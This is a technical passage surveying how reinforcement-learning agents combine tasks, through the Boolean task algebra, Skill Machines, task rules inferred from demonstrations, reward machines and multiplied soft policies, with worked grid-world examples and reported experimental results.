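The constraint result varied widely between runs (0.65 ± 0.52), and every episode in this environment depended on a single choice. On simulated walkers and other bodies, the soft model again explored more evenly, and it matched or exceeded the ordinary model's scores on sums of rewards when the randomness bonus was small. For ordinary rewards, the user can still calculate z by averaging and add the vectors of different tasks, but each new mixture of the other objectives needs its own search.

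## Combining goals with AND, OR and NOT

Logical tasks are a more common exception to weighted sums than the objectives the soft forward-backward model handles, and an agent can often solve them by direct calculation instead of a search. People state many tasks this way, for example when they ask a robot for a blue object that is not a box.

Weights are a clumsy way to express a request such as "blue but not a box". Suppose one feature records that the agent has picked up something blue and another that it has picked up a box. The weights (1, −1) make a blue ball worth 1, a blue box worth 0 and a red box worth −1. The right object scores highest, but the weights also make a red box worse than a blue one and a blue box no worse than nothing, and the request specifies neither preference. Weights cannot express some requests at all. If the agent should fetch something that is blue or a box but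 not both, both features need positive weights, so a blue box scores highest.

The Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues lets an agent apply "and", "or" and "not" to tasks it has already learned. A designer could instead give every kind of object its own feature, with separate weights for a blue box and a blue ball. A list of weights could then describe any selection of objects, but the list would grow with each new colour and shape, and someone would have to translate every request into weights.

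### Why ordinary values are not enough

The simplest test world is a grid of four rooms with a goal at the centre of each. Every move gives a reward of −0.1. At a goal the agent can choose to stay, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 2 if that goal satisfies the task and −0.1 if it doesn't. There is no discounting, so a value is the sum of rewards.

Suppose the agent stands in the bottom-right room, 2 moves from that room's goal, 6 from the top-right goal, 8 from the bottom-left and 12 from the top-left. It has learned a "top" task, completed by reaching either upper goal, and a "left" task, completed by reaching either left goal. Its best return is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 on the top task, at the top-right goal, and 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 on the left task, at the bottom-left goal.

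Only the top-left goal satisfies "top and left", and the agent can earn 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 there. Taking the smaller of the two known values gives 1.2, which is wrong. No other formula for combining them would do better, because an ordinary value function describes only the best goal for each task. Both values would be the same if the top-left goal were 20 moves away. "Not" fails for the same reason, since the value of 1.4 for "top" comes from the top-right goal and contains no information about the bottom goals that "not top" would accept.

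"Or" is easier because the best goal for "top or left" must be the best goal for one of the two tasks. Van Niekerk and colleagues had already shown that ordinary value functions are enough to solve "or" tasks, and a version of the result also holds for soft-optimal policies.

The repair is to store a value for every goal separately. An *extended value function* Q̄(s, g, a) gives the return for taking action a in state s and then going to goal g, whether or not the task wants g. To learn it, the agent practises with an altered reward that imposes a large penalty for stopping at any goal other than g. The penalty has to be so large that a nearby wrong goal never looks better than a distant right one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set it at or below

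(r_min − r_max) · D,

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards and D is the length of the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. With rewards between −0.1 and 2 and a D of 20, the penalty is at least 42.

An agent that practises the top task in this way also learns how to reach the bottom goals, and that stopping there gives a reward of −0.1. After each step, it updates its values for every goal it has met so far, so a single walk improves its values for many goals. It takes the action with the highest value for any single goal. This is generalised policy improvement with one policy for each goal, as the paper points out.

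### The algebra

The theorem concerns a family of tasks that share their states, actions, dynamics and end states. The dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting, and the tasks' rewards differ only at the goals. For two such tasks A and B, the best extended values satisfy

Q̄_(A or B) = max(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)

Q̄_(A and B) = min(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)

Q̄_(not A) = Q̄_all + Q̄_none − Q̄_A

for every state, goal and action. "All" is the task that wants every goal and "none" is the task that wants no goal.

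The proof is short. Because of the penalty, the best way to reach a given goal g is the same in every task, and so are the rewards collected along the way. Call their sum G(s, g, a). The extended value of any task is then G(s, g, a) + r(g), where r(g) is what the task pays for stopping at g. For "or", this gives

max(G + r_A(g), G + r_B(g)) = G + max(r_A(g), r_B(g)),

and the right-hand side is the extended value of a task that pays the larger of the two rewards, which is how the algebra defines "or". The other two formulas follow by the same step. An ordinary value function doesn't allow this step because the two tasks' values may refer to different goals, with different routes.

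The table shows the formulas evaluated at the agent's position in the bottom-right room. The "all", "none", "top" and "left" columns are learned, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Goal | Moves | All | None | Top | Left | Top and left | Not top | Top or left, not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 12 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Top-right | 6 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
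| Bottom-left | 8 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bottom-right | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The highest entry in each column identifies the goal the agent should choose. For "top and left" this is correctly the top-left goal (0.8). For "not top" it is the bottom-right goal (1.8), which is not a desired goal in either base task.

Two base tasks are enough here because they give each goal its own combination of labels. The top-left goal is top and left, the top-right goal is top and not left, and so on. The agent can combine "top" and "left" to build the task for each of the 16 subsets of the four goals. In general, K base tasks chosen this way yield 2^(2^K) tasks, whereas an agent that can only use "or" gets 2^K − 1.

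The formulas still hold when goal rewards take more than two values, but the usual laws of logic then fail. If a goal's reward can be 0, 0.5 or 1, "not" leaves 0.5 unchanged, so "A and not A" can give 0.5 instead of 0. The Boolean algebra therefore needs rewards with exactly two values at the goals. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) later extended the approach to arbitrary rewards by replacing the Boolean algebra with a lattice, a more general structure that keeps "and" and "or".

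### Testing it

Learning extended values takes more experience than learning ordinary ones, though only by a constant factor in the four-room experiments. In return, the agent has to learn fewer tasks. In a larger version of the grid with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues needed 7 base tasks, while the method that combines tasks only with OR needed 40.

They also tested the algebra in a simple video game in which the agent saw 84 × 84 pixel images and collected squares and circles in three colours. They trained neural networks on two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. Without further training, the agent then collected objects that were blue or square, blue squares, and objects that were blue or square but not both.

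Since the theorem's conditions seldom hold exactly, the researchers relaxed them in the four-room world. They added a reward for being near the goals, let the agent pass through goals that belonged to other tasks, and made some of its moves slip in the wrong direction. They compared the 16 combined tasks over 100,000 episodes each, and most of the policies were optimal or very close to it. In the video game, they placed the objects at random and ended the episode as soon as the agent touched an object that the task wanted. The agent could then no longer practise reaching anything beyond that object, which left visible dips in the learned values, but the combinations still worked. These results support using the formulas as approximations in small navigation tasks, where the agent can easily recover from a wrong move.

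### Adding order with Skill Machines

The algebra covers a single trip to a single goal, and Skill Machines link such trips together. The user writes the task in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language that adds terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". Software converts the formula into a *reward machine*, a diagram of the task's stages with a reward of 1 for the transition that completes the task and 0 for all others.

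One task asks a simulated robot to go to a green button and then to a red cylinder without ever entering a blue region. The agent first plans on the diagram, ignoring where objects are. With a discount of 0.9, the transition that completes the task has a value of 1, the transition from the start to "button reached" has a value of 0.9, and any transition caused by entering a blue region has a value of 0. At each stage, the agent pursues the transition with the highest value and avoids those with a value of 0. It uses the algebra to assemble the extended values for that goal, and moves to the next stage when it reaches the goal.

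The formulas in the previous example describe only where the agent stops, so a robot could drive through a blue region on its way to a button and still satisfy "button and not blue". Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add to the state a record of the constraints the agent has broken since the current stage began. A button reached through a blue region then counts as a different goal from one reached without entering blue, so the agent can use "and not" to rule out the first.

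They prove that for every task of this kind some skill machine acts optimally. The machine that the agent gets by planning on the diagram is guaranteed only to complete the task, provided that the agent can bring about every transition in the diagram from any state, and it may take a longer route than necessary. Because the agent plans each stage separately, the robot heads for the nearest button even if another is right next to the cylinder.

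In an office grid world, the agent learned the building blocks in 100,000 steps and was then given four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail without breaking any decorations. The longest task was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while anyone was in the office, and then patrol the rooms. Q-learning did not learn this task in 400,000 steps. The skill machine was near-optimal from the beginning, and became optimal when it was used to guide further Q-learning. In the video game, where the building blocks were neural networks, the combined policies were very close to optimal on average but sometimes failed on tasks with strict constraints, because small errors at each stage added up. The evidence from the continuous robot simulation consists of example trajectories.

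The proviso about transitions matters in practice because planning on the diagram relies on every transition being possible. In one altered version of the office, the agent could never leave one of the two coffee machines. When it started closer to that machine, it went there for coffee and got stuck. On another task, the most valuable transition required two conditions to hold at once, which no place satisfied, and the agent failed completely. These were zero-shot results, and in both cases the agent learned the optimal policy with further training.

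### Two learned functions

In the table for the four rooms, every entry in every column also appears in the same row under "all" or "none". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this always happens under the algebra's assumptions. A task's extended values for goal g are the same as those of the task where every goal is desired if g is one of its desired goals, and the same as those of the task where no goal is desired otherwise.

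The agent therefore does not need to learn "top", "left" or any other base task. It learns the values for "all" and "none", works out which goals the new task wants, and takes the values for those goals from "all" and the values for the rest from "none". "And" becomes the intersection of two sets of goals, "or" their union, and "not" the complement. With 16 goals, this method learns two extended value functions, compared with six for the original method, which also included "all" and "none".

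Even two functions may be more than necessary. The "all" and "none" columns differ by 2.1 in every row of the table, which is the difference between the two rewards for stopping. The proof of the algebra implies the same for any goal the agent can reach, so one function and one subtraction would be enough if the values were exact.

The same group had already noticed in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* that value functions take only two forms, and the training procedure for Skill Machines uses this shortcut. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof formalised it and tested whether the extra base tasks helped. In grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, both approaches reached the same performance, but selecting goals reached it sooner. In the video game, learning with base tasks took less training per network but more training in total. Selecting goals also made composition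 faster, and the gap widened as the number of goals grew.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's tests with slipping moves gave less favourable results for the algebra than the original tests. In the grid with 16 goals, both methods were close to the optimum when one move in ten slipped. When half the moves slipped, both fell well short, and the original formulas fell further. The gap between the methods was about 0.5 for tasks in which 20 to 40 per cent of the terms were negated, and about 1.3 when 60 to 80 per cent were, which is large given that the reward for reaching a goal is 2. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that the formula for "not" causes this gap because it combines three estimated values, each with its own error. In the video game, the two methods did equally well at every slip rate, though only one of the five test tasks used "not".

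### When the outcome is partly chance

Moves that slip at random cause a deeper problem than estimation errors. The algebra assumes an agent can choose a goal and then pursue it, but in a random world the best plan may be to leave the goal open. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct a world with a single decision and one action for every set of goals. Each action takes the agent to a random member of its set and carries a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the number of goals in the set, so larger sets have smaller penalties. Reaching a wanted goal gives a reward of 1.

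With two goals, red and green, there are three useful actions.

| Action | Cost | Return if red is wanted | Return if green is wanted | Return if either will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to red | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to green | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to one at random | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

An agent with perfect extended values considers one goal at a time, so the random action is worth at most 0.375 for red or for green, and less once the agent includes the penalty for ending at the wrong goal. When the task is "red or green", the agent therefore chooses a guaranteed outcome and earns 0.5, although it could have earned 0.875. Each of the three possible tasks has a different best action. With n goals there are 2ⁿ − 1 such tasks, all with different best actions, so 16 goals give 65,535. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no method that takes the maximum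 over the values of a small set of policies can be optimal in every random world.

Successor features get this example right. If the features are reaching red, reaching green and incurring the cost, the random action has ψ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.125), and the weights (1, 1, −1) give 0.875. The agent adds its chances of reaching the two goals, while the algebra takes their maximum. But the example has only one decision. In a random world with more decisions, ψ would depend on the policy the agent followed afterwards, so the agent would again need a library containing a suitable policy. For random dynamics in general, the algebra has only approximate guarantees. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* provides these guarantees and a way for the agent to decide whether to rely on its existing skills or learn the new task separately.

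### What the agent is combining

The 2026 result appears to weaken the case that the Boolean task algebra makes for combining rewards. The algebra's operations apply to rewards, and its theorem carries them over to values, but the reward seems to play a much smaller part than this suggests. In a deterministic world, the agent needs a long time to learn how to reach each goal and the total penalty along the way, and these are the same for every task. Each task adds one bit per goal, indicating whether the agent should pursue it, so combining two tasks means combining two lists of bits.

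Most of the ability to solve new tasks therefore comes from a library of goal-reaching policies, much as it came from a library of policies in generalised policy improvement. A set of cloned policies, one for each goal, could complete any of the 16 tasks in the four-room world if the agent picked an acceptable goal and ran the corresponding clone. Without values, the agent couldn't tell which acceptable goal was nearest, so it would sometimes take a longer route than necessary. Choosing the nearest goal is a real advantage of the value-based method, but a smaller one than being able to do the task at all.

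In the original algebra, the base tasks supplied the bits that label each goal. An agent that practised collecting blue objects learned from its rewards which objects counted as blue. An agent that only selects goals needs someone to label them, or has to learn the labels separately. Demonstrations could provide some labels, since a demonstrator who keeps walking past green coins to reach red ones probably doesn't want green. Researchers who infer logical rules from demonstrations try to recover this kind of information without first estimating a numerical reward.

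## Inferring task rules from demonstrations instead of scores

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) argue that numerical rewards learned from demonstrations combine badly, while yes-or-no rules combine well. The Boolean task algebra also uses yes-or-no goals, but its agent learns them from rewards, and each goal concerns only where a trip ends. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues infer rules from recorded behaviour alone, and these rules can cover the whole trip.

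In one example, a robot moves through a grid of coloured tiles. Yellow tiles are recharging stations, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot off. The robot must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one, and if it steps on a blue tile, it must step on a brown one before it goes to a yellow one.

The second part requires memory, as collecting red and then green did in the corridor. Beside a recharging station, a dry robot should go forward and a wet one should turn back to look for a brown tile. A designer who knows the rule can add "is wet" to the state, but a learner inferring the rule isn't told which part of the past matters. It can't simply store all of it, because ten moves in four directions make more than a million possible histories.

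### How a learned reward led into lava

The first part of the task needs no memory, so a reward should be able to express it. To test this, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles from the grid and applied maximum entropy IRL, a standard method that looks for reward weights under which an agent would meet each feature about as often as the demonstrator did. With a discount of γ = 0.69, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When the researchers removed one recharging tile and kept the reward and discount the same, the agent walked through lava to reach another station, although a safe route was available.

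For example, suppose recharging gives a reward of 1, touching lava gives a reward of −0.5, and the robot can choose among three routes.

| Route | Value at γ = 0.69 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps to the nearest safe station | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 3 steps to another station, with lava on the second step | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 8 steps to that station, around the lava | 0.07 | 0.48 |

While the nearest safe station exists, the robot goes there under either discount. Once it disappears, the robot with γ = 0.69 prefers the lava, because the heavy discount makes the long detour almost worthless, while the robot with γ = 0.9 takes the detour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount would fix their example too, but object that someone would have to notice the problem and choose the new discount, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

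The example is a fair warning about learned penalties, because a demonstrator who avoids lava when a safe route is close by shows that lava is bad but not how bad, which matters only when the safe route gets longer. It is weaker evidence about combining tasks, since the experiment changed the environment and did not add two rewards together. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that the behaviour from a weighted sum depends on the relative scales of the rewards. They also criticise methods that add the Q functions of soft-optimal policies, as Haarnoja and colleagues did. Those methods limit how far the result can fall short of pursuing both tasks, but a policy within that limit may still step into lava.

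### Rules as sets of trajectories

A *specification* φ is a set of trajectories, all of some fixed length, that count as doing the task. It also works as a reward for a whole trajectory ξ:

φ(ξ) = 1 if ξ is in the set, and 0 otherwise.

As in the Boolean task algebra, "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" takes the larger, but each score now belongs to a whole trajectory. The researchers also define implication:

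A implies B = max(1 − A(ξ), B(ξ)).

The score for "not A" is 1 − A(ξ), so the implication is false only for a trajectory that satisfies A and violates B. In the table, "and" combines the robot's two rules.

| Tiles the robot touches, in order | Recharge, avoid lava | Dry off before recharging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue, yellow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| blue, brown, yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
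| blue, brown, blue, yellow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red, yellow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue, brown | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To write such rules compactly, the researchers add three operators about the past. H means "at every step so far", P means "at least once so far", and "a S b" means that a has held ever since b last held. The drying rule is

H((yellow and P blue) implies (not blue S brown)).

In words, whenever the robot has been on a yellow tile after touching water, it had not touched water since it last dried off.

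By definition, any trajectory that scores 1 on an "and" combination scores 1 on each rule, so an agent cannot make up for touching lava by recharging sooner. The rules are defined by colours rather than positions, so they keep their meaning when someone moves the tiles.

A yes-or-no rule gives every failure the same score. If the only recharging station lies beyond the lava, no trajectory satisfies "recharge and avoid lava", and an agent that maximises the combined score has no reason to prefer standing still to walking into the lava. A person would probably say that avoiding lava comes first, but the rule does not include that priority. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that their format also cannot express a goal such as "run as fast as possible", but suggest that a yes-or-no goal can often produce the same behaviour. For example, if a runner has some chance of losing at every moment,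 the rule "win the race" is enough to make it hurry.

### Choosing a rule from demonstrations

Many rules fit any set of recordings, including the empty rule that allows everything. The researchers choose among them by comparing the demonstrator with chance. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and q the probability that an agent moving at random would satisfy it. They assume the least specific distribution over trajectories that satisfies the rule with frequency p, which is the maximum entropy principle again. Compared with random movement, this distribution makes every trajectory that follows the rule p/q times as likely and every other trajectory (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. With N demonstrations, the logarithm of the rule's likelihood, relative to random movement, is therefore about

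N · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

They also exclude any rule that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance. For five demonstrations, the formula gives these scores.

| Rule | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A loose rule | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A strict rule | 1 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| A strict rule, with one failed demonstration | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.8 |

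A strict rule ranks highest because a random agent would seldom follow it by accident, and one failed demonstration does not eliminate it. This preference for strictness can cause overfitting, since a rule that allowed only the five recorded trajectories would rank above every rule in the table. The method therefore depends on a sensible list of candidate rules.

In the experiment, a small grammar combined the four colours with the logical and past operators to produce 930 candidate rules. Calculating q is the slow part, so the program orders the rules from strict to loose and skips any rule that admits no more of the demonstrations than a stricter rule contained within it, since the looser rule cannot score higher. The program calculated q for 172 of the rules and found exactly the drying rule from five demonstrations in about 95 seconds.

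The robot already had "recharge and avoid lava" as a preprogrammed rule, so the experiment combined one inferred rule with one written by hand. The search also evaluated every candidate together with the known rule. The researchers checked that trajectories satisfying both rules exist, which means that an agent maximising the combined score has to do both tasks. They did not report running such an agent, or teach the same two-part task to a reward-learning method. The experiment shows that a rule with memory can be recovered from very few recordings. The safety of the combination follows from the definition of "and", so an experiment could add little evidence for it.

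### Demonstrators who slip

The 2017 method has trouble when the environment is partly random, because its distribution over trajectories treats the demonstrator as if it could foresee every slip. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give the example of an agent that heads for a yellow tile, gets blown off course and fails. A person watching would still guess what the agent wanted. The 2017 method ranked the full task below the empty rule, at a log-likelihood of −3.17, because it did not expect the agent to correct its course after a slip.

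Their replacement models a soft-optimal agent that learns about each slip only after it has happened. The agent receives a reward θ at the end of an episode if it satisfied the rule. The program works backwards, averaging over what the environment might do and taking a soft maximum over what the agent might do. It then adjusts θ until the modelled agent succeeds as often as the demonstrator. For the agent that was blown off course, this made the full task more than three times as likely as each alternative.

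The naive calculation grows exponentially with the length of the episode because it branches at every move and every slip. But many branches are equivalent under the rule. For example, nothing the robot does after touching lava affects whether it followed the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge such branches in a *binary decision diagram*, a compressed form of a decision tree, and prove that its size grows only linearly with the length of the episode.

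The test used the recharging task with a ten-step limit and a 1 in 32 chance of slipping left on each move. One of the six demonstrations failed because the robot kept slipping and could not dry off in time. The table gives the log-likelihood of the six demonstrations under each rule, relative to random movement.

| Rule | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
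| Avoid lava, and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task is e¹² (about 160,000) times as likely as the next most likely one. Its three parts fit the recordings very poorly on their own, with scores that add up to −27, while the combined rule scores 27. "Avoid lava" fits worse than random movement does, probably because an agent whose only goal was to avoid lava would keep further away from it than the demonstrator did.

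Reusable rules combine cleanly once the agent has them, but a learner cannot always learn them one at a time from demonstrations of the whole task. When it can't, it has to test combinations of rules, whose number doubles with each added rule, or watch demonstrations of each part separately. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored a handful of hand-picked rules and left open how to find good candidates and what prior probability to give each one.

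### Searching without a list of candidates

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addresses the first of those problems. Its method, DISS, represents a rule as a finite automaton, a diagram of stages joined by arrows, like the one inside a Skill Machine. Each colour the robot touches moves the automaton to another stage or leaves it where it is, and the trajectory satisfies the rule if the automaton ends in an accepting stage. There are far too many automata to list. With four colours and four stages, there are 4¹⁶, or about four billion, ways to draw the arrows, though many describe the same rule.

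DISS narrows the search by asking where the demonstrator's behaviour is surprising. In one demonstration, wind pushes the robot into water, and the robot then visits a brown tile before it continues. Under the rule "recharge and avoid lava", this detour is odd, since a shorter path leads straight to a yellow tile. DISS therefore

1. picks a decision that the current rule makes unlikely, here the turn towards the brown tile;
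2. uses the current rule to generate a path the robot might have taken instead, here the direct one;
3. labels that path as a failure and looks for small automata that agree with all the labels so far.

If the demonstrator's own choice looks too risky under the current rule, the method labels a failing path as a success. It repeats the cycle, favouring small automata that make the demonstrations unsurprising, and occasionally returns to an earlier guess in case a label was wrong.

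When DISS already had the lava rule, it needed one incomplete demonstration and fewer than six cycles to find a probable automaton. Without the rule, it needed two complete demonstrations, and its result improved sharply at around cycle 15, when it discovered that lava makes success impossible. DISS took 542 seconds in this harder test, compared with 617 for listing automata from the smallest upwards and 764 for a version of DISS that picked decisions at random. Both alternatives also found less probable automata. The time savings are modest and come from a single 8 × 8 grid, but the results show that a learner can work without a hand-made list of 930 rules.

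The automata still differed from the true one in places. With a planning horizon of 15 steps, some of these differences had almost no effect on what the robot could do, so the demonstrations could not show which version was correct. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. For example, behaviour in a grid without lava cannot show that the robot should avoid lava. Combining rules does not fix this, because a rule that is wrong in an untested case stays wrong in every combination that reaches that case.

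### Reward machines and graded preferences

The reward machines in Skill Machines give a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, so they are equivalent to yes-or-no rules. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who introduced reward machines in 2018, allowed any numerical reward on each transition, so a machine can also represent preferences. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning still works once the agent's state includes the machine's current state.

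Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, inferred such machines from behaviour alone. Their program starts with a random machine, changes some of its arrows and rewards at random, and tends to keep the changes that make a soft-optimal demonstrator's recorded actions more probable. They reused the lava and water grid and added an office world with two coffee machines, where delivering weak coffee from one gives a reward of 1 and delivering strong coffee from the other gives 2. In the office world, an agent trained on the inferred machine received a reward of 2.0 per episode, compared with 1.37 for the noisy demonstrator. In the lava grid, both received 1.0.

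This recovers a graded preference that yes-or-no rules lose, but the researchers gave the program the number of stages and the list of possible rewards, so it only had to decide which arrows carried the 2. It used between 100 and 1,000 episodes of demonstration. The agent performed the same task in the same grid, so the experiment did not test combining tasks. Topper and colleagues could not compare their program with the 2017 search because that search works out in advance which rules contain which others. With millions of possible machines, that means checking trillions of pairs and weeks or months of computing. *FORM* (2025) likewise reports that learning reward machines soon becomes infeasible as the number of stages or observable events grows.

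*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) replaces random search with logical constraints. If a demonstrator acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different stages of the task. The corridor task of collecting red and then green, for example, needs at least two stages. A solver then finds the smallest reward machine that puts the histories in each such pair in different stages. If the learner knows the demonstrator's behaviour after long enough histories, this machine provably leads to the same behaviour as the true one in the demonstrator's environment. The proof doesn't cover behaviour in other environments, or in combination with other machines.

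### Where the basic predicates come from

All the methods so far need someone to supply the *predicates*, the basic facts from which rules are built, such as "this tile is lava". In a grid with coloured tiles, these can be read directly from the grid. A robot with a camera would need a reliable detector for each one, and a learner cannot infer a rule about wetness if nobody provided a predicate for water.

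Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, try to remove this requirement. Their solver labels every state while it builds the machine, using only the demonstrator's behaviour. They prove that histories up to a length of |S| · u² are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of stages the machine may have. That is 24 steps for the six-cell corridor with two stages, and 576 for an 8 × 8 grid with three. The proof assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator would act after every such history, which is far more than a few recordings provide. The labels are also tied to particular states in one grid. If someone moved the water, the learner could not tell that the new tiles should get the old label, and the rule would no longer carry over to new layouts, which was what made it attractive.

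Language models offer a more practical source of predicates because they encode what words such as "key" and "door" refer to. *L*LM* (2024) still learns an automaton from demonstrations and labelled examples, but it also gives a language model a description of the task and prompts it with simple questions that it can answer with yes, no or unsure. Both the description and the option to answer "unsure" made the automaton easier to learn.

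*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) builds reward machines from a description and an image of each task instead of demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the whole machine, including code that detects each event and a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up the blue key". A second model criticises the draft and GPT-4o revises it. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, with the current stage's instruction as an extra input, encoded as a vector. Instructions with similar meanings have similar vectors, so what the agent learns about blue keys helps it with red ones.

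The machines made some very hard tasks learnable. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent rewarded only for mining a diamond made almost no progress, while one with a generated machine learned to collect wood, stone, iron and then the diamond. Results were similar on three long grid-world tasks with keys and doors. These gains come from rewarding intermediate steps, which is useful but separate from solving unseen mixtures.

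In the test on an unseen task, one agent trained on tasks A and B, then received a new machine for task C, whose stages resembled stages of A and B. It solved C without further training. This shows that the approach can work, but not how often, because the test covered one composite task and measured no success rate across many. A language model wrote the machine for C from scratch, rather than combining the machines for A and B by logic. The agent reused its ability to follow instructions like those it had practised, so its single network again served as a library of skills.

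The generated machines also needed some corrections from humans. In one task with a locked door, the machine had no arrow for dropping the key, and a human had to point this out. In another, the rewards were too sparse until a human suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. With the first machines for the robot arm tasks, the arm grasped an object but never moved it to its target. A human judged the events to be right and changed only the sizes of the rewards.

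## The case for policies: what can be combined without a reward

Unlike the methods so far, which add features, goal labels or predicates to the recordings before combining tasks, behavioural cloning uses the recordings alone. It learns how likely the demonstrator is to take each action, not just which action is the favourite. A demonstrator who goes left 60 per cent of the time, straight on 30 per cent and right 10 per cent has shown that straight on is an acceptable second choice. With a second demonstrator's probabilities as well, an agent can look for an action that suits both without knowing what either wanted.

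### Multiplying action probabilities

A soft-optimal policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/α). To turn these numbers into probabilities, we divide by their sum, which we can write using the *soft value* of the state:

V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α).

This is the expected return from s, including the bonus for randomness. The policy is then

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

Take two such policies with the same temperature, and two weights that add up to 1. Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

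π₁(a | s)^w₁ · π₂(a | s)^w₂ = exp((w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂)/α) · exp(−(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)/α).

The last factor depends on the state but not on the action, so it cancels when we rescale the products to add up to 1. This leaves the soft-optimal policy for w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂. An agent that multiplies two clones therefore acts exactly as it would if it had both Q functions and added them with these weights.

Suppose that a second demonstrator prefers going right as strongly as the first prefers left.

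| | Left | Right | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clone | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second clone | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Square root of the product | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Averaging the clones' action probabilities gives an agent that picks one clone at random and copies it, so going straight is its least likely action. Multiplying the probabilities makes going straight the most likely action, although neither demonstrator favoured it.

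The two temperatures have to match because log π contains Q/α. If the second demonstrator's temperature is ten times the first's, the second Q function counts a tenth as much in the product. An agent that knew the temperatures could adjust the exponents, but it cannot tell a high temperature from weak preferences using recordings.

The method also needs policies that leave some room for choice. If one clone always goes left and the other always goes right, the product of their probabilities is zero for every action. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that this makes deterministic policies poorly suited to composition, whereas a randomised policy shows which choices matter little to its task. For example, if a robot joint can move at any speed, each skill's policy might be a bell curve over speeds. If one curve is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other on −1 with a standard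 deviation of 1, their product is a bell curve centred on 0.98. The result is close to the first skill's preferred speed because its narrower curve represents a stronger preference.

Liu and Ahmad (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition*, combine skills while a simulated robot is moving. Each skill's policy is a bell curve over actions. They raise each policy to a power proportional to the skill's weight in the new task, then multiply the results. The product is also a bell curve, so the robot can sample from it immediately. Earlier imitation-learning work had used the same product without explaining why it was valid. Liu and Ahmad derive it by adding the skills' predicted values, assuming that the robot can carry out all the skills at once.

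### How well it worked on a robot arm

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested composition in a simulation where an arm pushed a cylinder across a table. One skill pushed it to a given horizontal position and ignored the vertical one, and another did the reverse. Combining the two should leave the cylinder where the two target lines cross. The table gives the final distance from that point for three methods. The soft skills were trained with soft Q-learning, and the bell-curve skills were trained with a method whose policies can prefer only one action in each state.

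| Target | Soft policy trained for the target | Two soft skills combined | Two bell-curve skills combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

The combined soft skills ended up about as close to the target as policies trained for that exact target, though the uncertainties were often nearly as large as the distances. The Gaussian skills gave both the best and the worst results.

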